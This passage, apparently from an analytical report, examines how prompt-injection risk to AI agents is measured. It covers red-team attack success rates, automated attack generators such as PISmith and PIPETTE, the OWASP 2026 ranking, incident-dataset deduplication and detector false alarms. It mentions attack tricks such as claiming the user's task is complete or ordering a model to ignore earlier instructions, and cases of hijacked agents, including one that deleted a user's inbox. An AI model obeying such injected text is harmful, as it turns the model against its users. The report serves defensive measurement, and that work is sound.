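A second coding test in the same document gave a very different result. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, then let it make 200 attempts on each of the same scenarios against Fable 5.1. The program succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's extra detectors on, it succeeded in 2.05% of attempts, and at least once in 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target so well and risk discovery with every attempt.

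The two tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5 on the contest attacks (1.0% versus 4.8%) but worse on the coding scenarios, where the program succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* gave Opus 5's attack success rate after 15 attempts as 2.0%. The later figure of 4.8% comes from an enlarged test with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios, so the increase alone doesn't show that Opus 5 became less safe.

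### Why a success rate is not a frequency

A success rate measures how often an attack works after an attacker has placed an instruction and an agent has read it. It doesn't measure how often attackers place instructions or how often agents read them. Web pages make up one sixteenth of the runs in the DeepSeek Harness study because Ying and colleagues wanted 16 groups of equal size. The study would have the same number of runs for emails as for skills even if criminals used malicious emails far more often.

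The overall rate also depends heavily on how many cases the designer includes for each channel. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 of LivePI's 169 cases, or 10.7%, including all 15 group chat cases. If each of the seven channels had equal weight, the same results would give about 50%. Neither figure estimates the risk to a real user, who might never add the agent to a group chat.

### Large collections with few distinct attacks

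Companies sometimes advertise how many successful attacks they have collected in tests, and developers train agents on such collections to make them more resistant. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that collecting more attacks leads to better protection. It compared two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that learn to write prompt injections by trial and error. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

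The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and of a Llama model on each collection and attacked them with three methods not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
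| Llama, supervised training | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 5 | 6 |

The program that had found more attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. He et al. think this is partly because such programs find one trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, and reuse it across tasks. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

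To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful attack and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. They scored how well that set explained a separate collection of attacks, from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. PIPETTE, the researchers' own program, which is rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.6.

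The evidence on repetition is stronger than the evidence that a larger collection makes a worse defence. Only one of the four gaps is wider than two tasks. For Llama, the collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, adds that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the percentages come from a stress test of known weak spots.

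Training can also lower the attack success rate by making an agent give up whenever it sees a suspicious sentence, but such an agent is of little use. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model completed fell from 40% to 15%. He et al. therefore report both attack success and ordinary task completion for PIPETTE. Attackers who kept rewriting their text succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, while Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

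Human attackers also repeat themselves, and fewer than half of the emails in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest were distinct. About 29,000 distinct emails made the assistant use its tool, and about 3,000 of those also avoided detection. The organisers had GPT-5.4 sort the successful attacks from the second phase by technique, which produced 12 families. Other researchers define distinct attacks differently. According to *AutoPI* (2026), one project counts each combination of consequence, method and environment as a separate attack, while Google rewards new techniques in its tests of Gemini 4 without publishing how it distinguishes them. Totals of "distinct attacks" from different teams are therefore not comparable.

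### From test results to an estimate of risk

Test results become more useful when somebody combines them with data on frequency. For each channel $c$, the expected number of successful attacks is

$$R_c \times f_c \times s_c$$

where $R_c$ is the number of items the agent reads, $f_c$ is the share of them that contain an injection, and $s_c$ is the success rate. Adding up the channels gives a total, and multiplying each term by the average loss would turn it into an estimate of harm.

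Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 emails and loads 100 skills a year, and one email in 10,000 and one skill in 1,000 contain an injection. These numbers are invented, but assume attack success rates of 3.3% for email and 15% for skills, roughly those in the DeepSeek Harness study. The company should then expect 0.33 successful attacks a year through email and 0.015 through skills. Email would account for about 20 times as many successful attacks, although an injected skill is more than four times as likely to work. Different volumes or injection rates could reverse the order.

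For web pages, Common Crawl gives at least a rough figure for $f_c$, eight injected pages per million. Multiplying this by the 1.6% success rate from the 5,200 summarisation trials gives about one followed instruction per eight million pages read. Using the roughly 5% success rate for web pages in DeepSeek Harness gives about one per 2.5 million. Both estimates assume that agents visit pages in the same proportions as Common Crawl does. Most of the instructions on the injected pages are requests for something like random numbers, not money.

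No comparable public figure exists for email, chats, shared documents or skills. The missing figure is how often agents in real use read injected text in each channel. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to measure this, by checking a random sample of what their models read. They could then replay the injections they find on a test copy of the agent to measure the success rate of attacks that people actually send. These may be much cruder than the attacks that researchers write or contest winners refine over hundreds of attempts.

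## Merged collections and the OWASP ranking of 2026

Without figures on how often working agents read injected text, people often merge existing records to get an overall picture. A merged collection can have thousands of entries, and the total depends on which records its makers include and how they remove duplicates.

### An open dataset of 7,725 entries

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a free dataset maintained by a developer with the username emmanuelgjr. It had 7,725 entries in June 2026, according to the maker's announcement. A case can enter on any of four grounds:

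- Somebody exploited, breached or misused a generative AI system or agent in the real world.
- A software maker or vulnerability list disclosed a flaw in AI software.
- Researchers demonstrated an attack, with a credible proof of concept and a public write-up.
- A security researcher published a red-team finding in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

Each entry needs at least one URL where readers can check it. Cases that involve only bias or unfairness don't qualify. Only the first ground for inclusion requires a real event, and the AI Incident Database would normally exclude from its incident count any case that meets only the other three.

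The dataset draws on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and MITRE ATLAS. It also includes vulnerability records that match any of 56 keywords, OWASP's round-ups of notable cases, AI companies' threat reports, academic papers and dozens of security blogs.

Two of its sources are testing tools. Garak, a program from the chip maker Nvidia, tests language models for weaknesses by sending them sets of attack prompts called probes. The dataset has one entry for each probe, and one for each attack plugin or strategy in a similar tool called promptfoo. A probe represents a type of attack and has no victim. Such entries are useful in a catalogue of techniques, but ten new probes in the next version of garak would wrongly add ten to a count of incidents.

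### Four rules for finding duplicates

The same case can reach the dataset through several sources. A program therefore compares the entries and merges two of them if they share one of the following, checked in this order:

1. a CVE number;
2. a number from a source database, such as an AI Incident Database entry;
3. a web address;
4. a similar title, with dates no more than a year apart.

A shared CVE number can cause reports of separate attacks on the same flaw to be merged. For example, if researchers disclose a flaw in March and criminals use it against two companies in May, the three reports become one entry if they all carry the CVE number. Merges can also form chains, because a merged entry keeps all the CVE numbers of its parts. A news story that mentions five unrelated flaws could therefore join five separate records.

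Grouping entries by source number preserves the original editors' decisions about what counts as one incident. If the AI Incident Database treats a campaign against many victims as one incident, so will the dataset. The OECD's monitor can list a story twice when it returns to the news, and this rule would not join the two entries because their numbers differ. An official table links some OECD entries to the AI Incident Database, and the program uses it to give both versions of a case the same number.

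The third rule wrongly merges entries when one page covers several cases. Sewani's article for Forcepoint describes ten web injections. If the dataset had an entry for each and all ten linked only to that article, the program would merge them into one. But two newspapers' articles about the same attack have different addresses, so the program would have to rely on their titles.

Titles are the least reliable guide to whether two records describe the same case. Records of different flaws in the same coding agent may have nearly identical titles, and accounts of a single flaw may have very different ones. For example, "GrafanaGhost Indirect Prompt Injection" and "GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration" describe the same case but share only one distinctive word. A strict matching program would keep them separate, and a looser one would merge more unrelated cases.

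After a merge, the entry keeps the highest severity that any of its sources gave. This makes widely covered cases look worse. If each source independently rated one case in ten as critical, an entry from a single source would have a 10% chance of being critical, but an entry merged from four sources would have a 34% chance:

$$1-0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

The merged entry also keeps every risk label from its sources, so it counts as prompt injection even if only one source mentions prompt injection and three others give a different cause. Arslan's catalogue for AIMultiple has the opposite tendency because it gives each case only one category.

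### Prompt injections in the dataset

There are two ways to find the dataset's prompt injections, and they will probably give different totals. One, shown in the maker's announcement, is to select entries with OWASP's label for prompt injection. An entry can have several OWASP labels, so this would include a case also labelled as excessive agency.

The other way is to use the "attack vector" field, which has one value per entry. Despite its name, the field doesn't reliably record the channel. Some values, such as prompt injection and supply chain, describe how an attacker gets in, while others, such as data exfiltration and remote code execution, describe what happens next. An email injection that steals files could fit under either "prompt injection" or "data exfiltration", and neither value would show that the text arrived by email.

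Each entry also has a quality tier: curated, reviewed or auto. The announcement doesn't give the size of each tier or the number of prompt injections in it, but anyone can count both using the full table on the dataset's website. To find attacks on real systems, they would also have to select the category "real-world" and leave out research, red-team findings, vulnerability disclosures, threat reports and policy documents.

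### How OWASP ranked the risks

OWASP based earlier editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on the votes of practitioners alone. For the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, it also used records of past cases. ReversingLabs, a software security company, and Help Net Security describe the method, partly in the project leaders' own words:

1. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database.
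2. It built classifiers to read the records and sort them by risk. Of the total, 6,639 had enough detail, so 1,075 records, or 14%, dropped out.
3. Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most.
4. The project gave the vote a weight of 75% and the incident data a weight of 25%.

The project leaders gave the vote most of the weight because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who work on these systems. They considered a quarter of the weight enough for the data to move an entry by a tier where it differed sharply from the vote. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to use in its decisions.

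Invicti gives the full ranking:

| Place in 2026 | Risk | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 |
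| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 |

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, false or misleading output that people or other programs rely on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. It rose two places. Sensitive Information Disclosure and Excessive Agency, the risk that an AI system has more power to act than it needs, ranked about the same in the vote and the incident record.

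The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents, so its average would be at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

If Sensitive Information Disclosure was second in both the vote and the incident data, its average rank would be 2, ahead of prompt injection. Prompt injection would stay first under this method only if incidents had a weight below 10%, so OWASP must have combined the results in some other way. If it averaged scores instead of ranks, prompt injection could stay first, but its lead in the vote would have to be more than a third of its deficit on incidents. OWASP could also have decided separately to keep prompt injection at the top.

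Prompt injection ranked outside the top ten but could still have accounted for up to 603 of the 6,639 records, if OWASP ranked the risks by number of records and gave each record one label. At least ten risks would then have had at least as many records as prompt injection, so its share could have been at most one eleventh.

In its press release of 2 September, OWASP (2026) describes the records as thousands of "real-world AI security incidents", but many are vulnerability records, which need not involve an attack. The ranking therefore compares practitioners' fears with a mixture of known vulnerabilities and known harm.

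### Is OWASP's collection the same as the open dataset?

OWASP's 7,714 records and the open dataset's 7,725 entries may be two versions of one collection, since the counts are close and both combine vulnerability records with reports of harm. According to a repost, the dataset's announcement appeared on 3 June, two months before the OWASP list.

But the two projects describe their sources differently. OWASP used vulnerability databases and one AI-harm database, while the dataset draws on at least three collections of AI harms, as well as testing tools, blogs and papers. The dataset lists OWASP's round-ups as a source, but neither project's announcement connects the two collections. The similar totals may be a coincidence.

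Comparing the two lists of records would show whether OWASP used the dataset. If it did, some of its "incidents" could be garak probes, and many could be laboratory demonstrations.

### Eight incidents in one quarter

OWASP also publishes a much shorter list of notable cases every quarter. OWASP (2025) explained in an earlier round-up that it finds cases through online sources and direct reports, and includes research on vulnerabilities as well as documented exploits. The OWASP (2026) round-up for the first quarter covers 1 January to 11 April and is not meant to be exhaustive. The news site Claw Times lists its eight incidents:

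| Case | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Mexican government agencies | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools to prepare break-ins that exposed about 150 GB of tax and voter data |
| OpenClaw | An agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox |
| Meta | An internal agent exposed data because of faulty permissions or settings |
| Google's Vertex AI | An agent had excessive permissions that could be abused |
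| Claude Code | A leak of source code and a campaign that used it to spread malware |
| Mercor and LiteLLM | A supply-chain breach that affected AI laboratories |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited a flaw that let them run code |
| GrafanaGhost | An indirect prompt injection could extract data |

Only GrafanaGhost is described as prompt injection. In the Mexican case, the AI tools worked for the attackers, so it belongs with attacks that use AI. Claw Times says that someone exploited the Vertex AI weakness, but SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* says that researchers uncovered it. A count of real attacks could therefore differ depending on which article a reader used.

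Prompt injection accounts for one of the eight cases (12.5%), but this is a share of the cases OWASP chose to write about. OWASP also concludes in the round-up that AI attacks have moved from theory to real exploitation, and that prompt injection has become a practical way to leak companies' data. Eight selected cases can illustrate such a change but can't establish it, especially since the only prompt injection among them is a method for stealing data with no known victim.

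The number of cases per quarter is no better a measure of the trend. OWASP selected six cases for the second quarter, two fewer than for the first. The two periods also overlap from 1 to 11 April, so a case from those days could appear in both.

### The defence effect, premise by premise

OWASP's explanation for the low incident count is the defence effect. In the words of its document, which Infosecurity Magazine quotes, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The full argument depends on four premises:

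1. Attackers often try prompt injection.
2. Companies work unusually hard to stop it.
3. Their defences stop many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.
4. A successful attack would probably have entered a public database, but a stopped one doesn't.

If all four are true, the public count understates the danger that companies would face without their defences.

The evidence for the first premise varies by channel. Injected text is far more common in résumés than on public web pages, and there is no public rate for email. Attackers clearly try prompt injection, but it is unknown how often they do so with a serious aim.

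OWASP's support for the second premise is partly circular. Infosecurity Magazine presents the high vote as a sign of how much effort teams put into prompt injection, and that effort is then used to explain why the vote and the incident record disagree. A vote shows what people worry about, and they may worry about a risk without putting much effort into it. Figures on security budgets or staff time would be independent evidence.

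Tests support the third premise. Detectors stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in both the LLMail-Inject contest and Anthropic's coding test. But these systems were well protected, and many companies may have weaker defences or none.

Wilson is also less optimistic about detection than the defence effect might suggest. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to recognise their attacks. If so, detection alone is unlikely to keep the number of successful attacks low for long. Limits on what the model can do may still prevent serious harm. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, gives the example of a hijacked agent that can reach only one record instead of a whole database. He says this turns a breach into a log entry, which companies rarely publish.

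The fourth premise fits incident databases much better than vulnerability databases, because a CVE record doesn't require an attack. If a coding agent can be hijacked through a project file, a researcher can report the flaw even if every customer has blocked the attack. More attention to prompt injection may increase the number of vulnerability records, because companies that care about it pay people to look for it. Good design can still lower the number by preventing flaws, but strong defences at the companies that use the software shouldn't remove existing flaws from the lists.

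The conclusion also depends on what "risk" means. A low count may accurately reflect the harm that occurs now but understate the harm that would occur if companies dropped their defences. OWASP's argument is a good reason to keep paying for defences, but weaker evidence that prompt injection currently does more damage than the other nine risks.

The security company Citadelo concludes instead from the same list that exploitation of prompt injection in production is becoming rarer, mostly because teams focus on prevention. But a low place in one year's ranking can't show a trend. That would require comparable counts from at least two years.

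### How other explanations produce the same count

Prompt injection could also have a low count because editors file cases under their consequences, because companies fix flaws without recording them, or because attacks are rare. The table uses invented figures to show how each could reduce the count to the same number. The first row is the starting point, and each of the others changes one figure by a factor of ten.

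| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Published | Labelled as prompt injection | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100 |
| Strong defences | 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Cases filed under their consequence | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Unrecorded cases | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 100% | 10 |
| Real rarity | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 10 |

The count of ten is therefore no evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. Several may also be true at once.

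Another possible reason for prompt injection's low rank is that the databases contain so many ordinary software bugs. These would leave the count at 100 but give other risks far more records. A program that uses a language model can have a weak password check or an outdated component like any other program, and a keyword search for AI software will find those flaws too. Most of the 100 language-model advisories that Shifat and colleagues examined did not involve prompt injection.

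The *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis* of the OWASP list used 342 harm entries. If OWASP's own collection had a similar number, about 95% of its 6,639 records would be vulnerability records. Misinformation's high rank is hard to reconcile with this, since software makers rarely assign a CVE number to a wrong answer. Either the harm entries had more influence than their number suggests, or the classifiers labelled some software flaws as misinformation. OWASP could test whether ordinary bugs lowered prompt injection's overall rank by ranking the risks separately for each database. If prompt injection ranked much higher among the harm entries than among the vulnerability records, ordinary bugs would be a likely cause.

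### Cases filed under their consequence

One prompt injection can fit several of OWASP's ten risks. The OpsTree REMS flaw, which exposed a system prompt, could count as Prompt Injection or as Hidden Context Exposure. EchoLeak could count as Sensitive Information Disclosure, and an injected web page that makes an agent delete files could count as Excessive Agency. OWASP's round-up gives its cases several labels. It assigned the Mexican breach to Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and a third risk from OWASP's list for agents.

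Shifat and colleagues' sample gives some support to this explanation. Advisories that involved prompt injection made up 18% of the sample, and half of them were labelled as another weakness. Prompt injection accounted for at most 9% of OWASP's records if each record got one label. The two collections differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a difference in labelling could account for much of the gap.

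OWASP could check this by having people review a random sample of the 6,639 records and note whether injected text played any part in each case. If they found many injections under Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Hidden Context Exposure, the low rank would be largely due to how the records were classified.

### Unrecorded fixes and real rarity

Prompt injection flaws may be fixed without a record more often than other flaws, because some of the most widely used assistants are hosted services, which vendors can update without users installing anything. A supply-chain flaw in a package that people install is more likely to need a public warning.

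The evidence that would support this explanation is in the companies' own files. If OpenAI, Google and Microsoft published how many injection flaws they had fixed and how many of those had a public record, outsiders could estimate the share that went unrecorded. Bug bounty records would also help, if they came from companies that accept prompt injection reports, which some refuse. If prompt injection made up a much larger share of valid reports for hosted assistants than of CVE records for AI software, unrecorded fixes would be a plausible reason.

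Attacks may also be uncommon because criminals have easier methods, such as ordinary phishing emails and stolen passwords, which don't require them to know which assistant a victim uses. The web scans found very few attempts to steal data, which is consistent with this explanation. The Grok and Bankrbot theft shows that criminals can make money from prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often they do.

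Counts of blocked attacks would help to show whether attacks are rare or defences are stopping them. OWASP's explanation would gain support if filters stopped many injections that worked when replayed on an unprotected copy of the same assistant, while rarity would be more likely if they stopped few serious attempts. The replay is important because a filter may also block crude text that no model would have followed.

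Another test would be to compare companies that use similar agents and face similar attackers. The defence effect implies that companies with weak defences suffer many more successful attacks than those with strong defences, whereas if attacks are rare, both groups should suffer few. Investigators would have to search the logs of both groups, because companies with weak defences may also be worse at noticing attacks.

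Public records are beginning to include some of the necessary information. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* lists, for each case, whether a safeguard existed, whether it worked and whether anyone was harmed. If most successful injections in the registry hit agents without safeguards, that would fit the defence effect. But the registry covers only disclosed events, so it can't be used to count unreported attacks that safeguards stopped.

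## How the way of counting changes the result

Strong defences may keep successful prompt injections out of the public record, but counting rules can also distort a total on their own. This distortion is hard to see in real data because nobody knows the true number of attacks. Worked examples with invented figures can show it because they specify the true number at the start.

### Two accurate lists with opposite results

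Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 successful direct injections and 1,000 successful indirect ones in a year. (All figures here are invented.) People publish 20% of the direct attacks, because an attack on a public chatbot often produces an amusing screenshot. They publish only 4% of the indirect attacks, because many victims never notice them. The maintainers of an incident database then file half of the published cases of each kind under prompt injection and the rest under labels such as data leak.

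A vulnerability list, by contrast, includes 10% of the indirect cases but only 1% of the direct ones, because a user who makes a chatbot say something silly usually gains no access to anything. For simplicity, we assume that each attack uses a different flaw.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Published cases | 200 | 40 |
| Incident database, filed as prompt injection | 100 | 20 |
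| Vulnerability list | 10 | 100 |

Someone who read only the database would conclude that direct injection is five times as common as indirect injection, while someone who read only the vulnerability list would conclude that indirect injection is ten times as common as direct. Every entry in both sources is correct. Together they contain 110 direct and 120 indirect cases, which happens to be close to the true ratio. If the vulnerability list included twice as many cases in the same proportions, the totals would be 120 and 220.

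Mengesha and colleagues count six filters between a harmful event and a database entry, and the biases at these stages multiply. If 70% of the attacks through one channel pass each filter, about 12% reach the database ($0.7^6 \approx 0.118$). If 50% of the attacks through another channel pass each filter, only 1.6% do ($0.5^6 \approx 0.016$). Even if both channels had the same number of attacks, the first would look more than seven times as common as the second.

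### False alarms when attacks are rare

Counts from detection software can overstate the number of attacks because they include false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company checks a million messages, of which one in 10,000 is an attack, and that its detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The detector would flag 10,094 messages, although only 100 were attacks.

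$$100 \times 0.95 = 95 \text{ attacks} \qquad 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999 \text{ false alarms}$$

The detector flags about 10,094 messages, and fewer than 1% of them are attacks. If the company reported all the flagged messages as "prompt injection attempts", it would overstate the number of attacks a hundredfold.

The trend in flags would be even less informative. If the number of attacks tripled, flags would rise by only 2%. But if an update to the detector raised its false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, flags would rise by half with no change in attacks.

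The share of flags that are correct is called precision. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, calculate it as

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of items that are attacks, $t$ is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. When $\pi$ is tiny, the false alarms outweigh everything else unless $f$ is tiny too.

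Developers rarely test detectors under such conditions. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's tool calls. In test sets that contained both harmless and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. They then tested their own detectors, one of which scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one about 88% of the time. By the formula, about 80% of its alerts would be correct if half of all sessions were hijacked. With 2% hijacked, only 7.6% were correct, or about 12 false alarms for every real one.

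The 7.6% false-alarm rate also depended on which harmless sessions the researchers included. The rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as they changed the share of those sessions that looked suspicious. A company's false-alarm rate may therefore depend on what its staff work on.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that one detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of attacks caught. It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. The researchers chose those prompts to provoke mistakes, so a third is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. But a security firm whose employees often discuss prompt injection could count many of their harmless messages as attacks.

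The invented false-alarm rate of 1% is not especially harsh. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at the same rate because a system that screens every tool reply sees far more harmless replies than injected ones.

False alarms also affect what people learn about the attacks. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which examines a detector of responses to announcements, points out that when a detector builds a dataset, the same rule produces the true and false entries, so the false ones are not random noise. If a prompt injection detector looks for orders to ignore earlier instructions, nearly all of its 10,094 flagged messages will contain such orders. An analyst might then report that most attackers write this way. Manually checking the flags, or at least a random sample, would expose the problem.

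### A rising count and a falling rate

Suppose a database records 100 successful attacks on agents in one year and 200 in the next, while the number of agents in use grows from one million to four million. The count has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 100 to 50 attacks per million agents. Investigators have twice as many cases to handle, while a company that runs a single agent faces a lower risk than before.

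The rate per agent could have fallen even further. If the database recorded 10% of all attacks in the first year and 20% in the second, perhaps because journalists had become interested, its 100 entries in the first year and 200 in the second would mean there were 1,000 attacks in each year. The rate per agent would then have fallen by three quarters.

Mengesha and colleagues analyzed a real example outside security, American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many people use chatbots. Between 2024 and 2025, conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. But all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from 60% to 33%. Because these estimates are rough, the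 researchers also accounted for uncertainty and found a 59% probability that use was growing while the risk per conversation fell.

The method was also tried on cyberattacks, but it did not produce a classification because attackers do not declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. Prompt injection has the same two problems, and there are also few counts of how many agents are in use.

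Changes in reporting can push a trend in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public attention brings more reports to the AI Incident Database as use grows, which can make harm appear to rise with use. As AI becomes routine, individual failures may attract less coverage, and the resulting under-reporting is probably the larger effect, according to the proposal. It also warns that companies' own totals, such as the number of accounts they ban, depend partly on how much they spend on detection.

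*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to show this uncertainty as a range for the true trend. The range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. To get a better denominator, the paper recommends working with the companies that run the systems and using their audit data.

### Filing by cause or by consequence

When a prompt injection in an email leaks customer records, editors can classify the incident by its cause or by the harm it did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of classification scheme, and MIT's risk researchers publish one of each. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used the MIT scheme for kinds of harm, which has 24 categories, to compare AI incidents with companies' stock-market filings. It put Meta's warning to investors about "prompt injection,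 errors, and other issues related to AI agents" under security vulnerabilities. A count of that category therefore mixes prompt injections with every other kind of security flaw.

Coders can agree on every label and still obscure what caused a failure. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two people independently sorted 20 AI failures into six classes and gave all 20 the same labels. Two of the failures involved legal advice or citations that a model had made up. Both people classified these by their consequence, as legal liability, although by mechanism they were model errors. A count of made-up answers based on those labels would miss both cases.

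Classifying attacks by cause also involves difficult choices. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents, identified 284 distinct attacks, and assigned each to one class according to its decisive mechanism. The prompt injection class contains 57 attacks (20%), and the tool class contains 70. An instruction hidden in a tool's description counts as a tool attack because it depends on manipulating the tool's interface, but many definitions would call it prompt injection. Moving all 70 tool attacks into the prompt injection class would raise its share to 45%, and moving only some of them would give a share between 20% and 45%.

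The ranking of the two classes also depends on what is counted. Attacks on tools come first by number of attacks, but prompt injection comes first by number of sources, 38 to 21. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that their shares reflect what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen.

### When coders disagree

Even with a fixed scheme, two people can read the same records and produce different totals. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 records involve prompt injection. A cautious coder labels only 30 of the 50. A generous coder labels those 30, another 15 of the 50, and 19 unrelated records. Their totals are 30 and 64, although they agree on 96.6% of the records. The agreement looks high because both correctly leave most records unlabeled.

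Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In this invented example, kappa is 0.62, which makes the disagreement clearer than the 96.6% agreement rate does but still doesn't show that one total is twice the other.

Truong-Le and colleagues published unusually detailed figures on how their two coders disagreed. Working separately from the same sources, one coder identified 280 attacks and the other 251. The totals are close, but only 164 of the 367 attacks identified appeared on both lists. Both coders had assigned a class to 159 of these shared attacks, and they chose the same class for 78.6% of them (a kappa of 0.75). That makes 125 attacks that both coders found and classified the same way, about a third of the 367. Some of the mismatch arose because one coder split an attack that the other treated as a single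 case. The team settled the differences by going back to the sources and arrived at a final count of 284 attacks.

People who tag incidents tend to disagree most where they have to rely most on judgement. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five AI security incidents. On average, the tags they shared made up 71% of all the tags they used. They disagreed most about harm, and two of them had much less background in that subject than the third. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reports that better definitions and examples reduce such variation but don't remove it.

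Language models now do much of the work of classifying incident records, and their accuracy varies by category. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* describes how three models sorted the records behind OWASP's ranking and how people checked a sample. About 93% of the records labelled as prompt injection belonged there, compared with 31% for Hidden Context Exposure and 13% for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. The Hidden Context Exposure figure was low because the models had trouble separating attacks that reveal a hidden prompt from attacks that override it, and many real cases do both.

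The 93% precision doesn't show how many prompt injections were put in other categories. The analysis corrected each category for the estimated number of cases wrongly included or missed, and placed prompt injection 12th among 20 candidate risks, with a 90% interval from 4th to 18th. Infosecurity Magazine and others reported that prompt injection would miss the top ten on incidents alone, but that finding is a best estimate with a wide margin of error. The expert vote may also have included fewer people than it seems, since the analysis gives about 29 survey respondents, while press accounts mention hundreds of voters.

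### Duplicates and entries that cover thousands

Duplicates distort the results most when they affect one channel more than another. If ten email attacks are each entered twice because they returned to the news, while ten web attacks are each entered once, email will look twice as dangerous.

Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and removed duplicates. They ended with 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor alone. Earlier that year, Mengesha and colleagues had found 9,218 incidents in that monitor, excluding hazards. The combined dataset therefore included about a third fewer incidents from the monitor, even though the monitor had kept growing. Some of the removed entries repeated others, some described no actual harm, and some were already in one of the other databases.

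Duplicates can also exaggerate growth. Mengesha and colleagues reduced the 77 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 to three cases. There were 8 entries and one case for 2024, so the number of entries rose almost tenfold while the number of cases tripled.

The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem. It had 12 matching entries for 2025, but a language model estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful events. Two entries accounted for nearly all of these events because they described large groups of users or chatbots. Counting each entry as one incident hides the scale of those two, but counting events makes the total depend almost entirely on them.

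### Language and media attention

Suppose two countries, one of them English-speaking, each have 200 successful attacks, and local newspapers report 20 in each. If a database's contributors read every report in English but only one in ten in the other country's language, the database will contain 20 cases from the English-speaking country and 2 from the other. These figures are invented, but studies of the databases have found biases of this kind.

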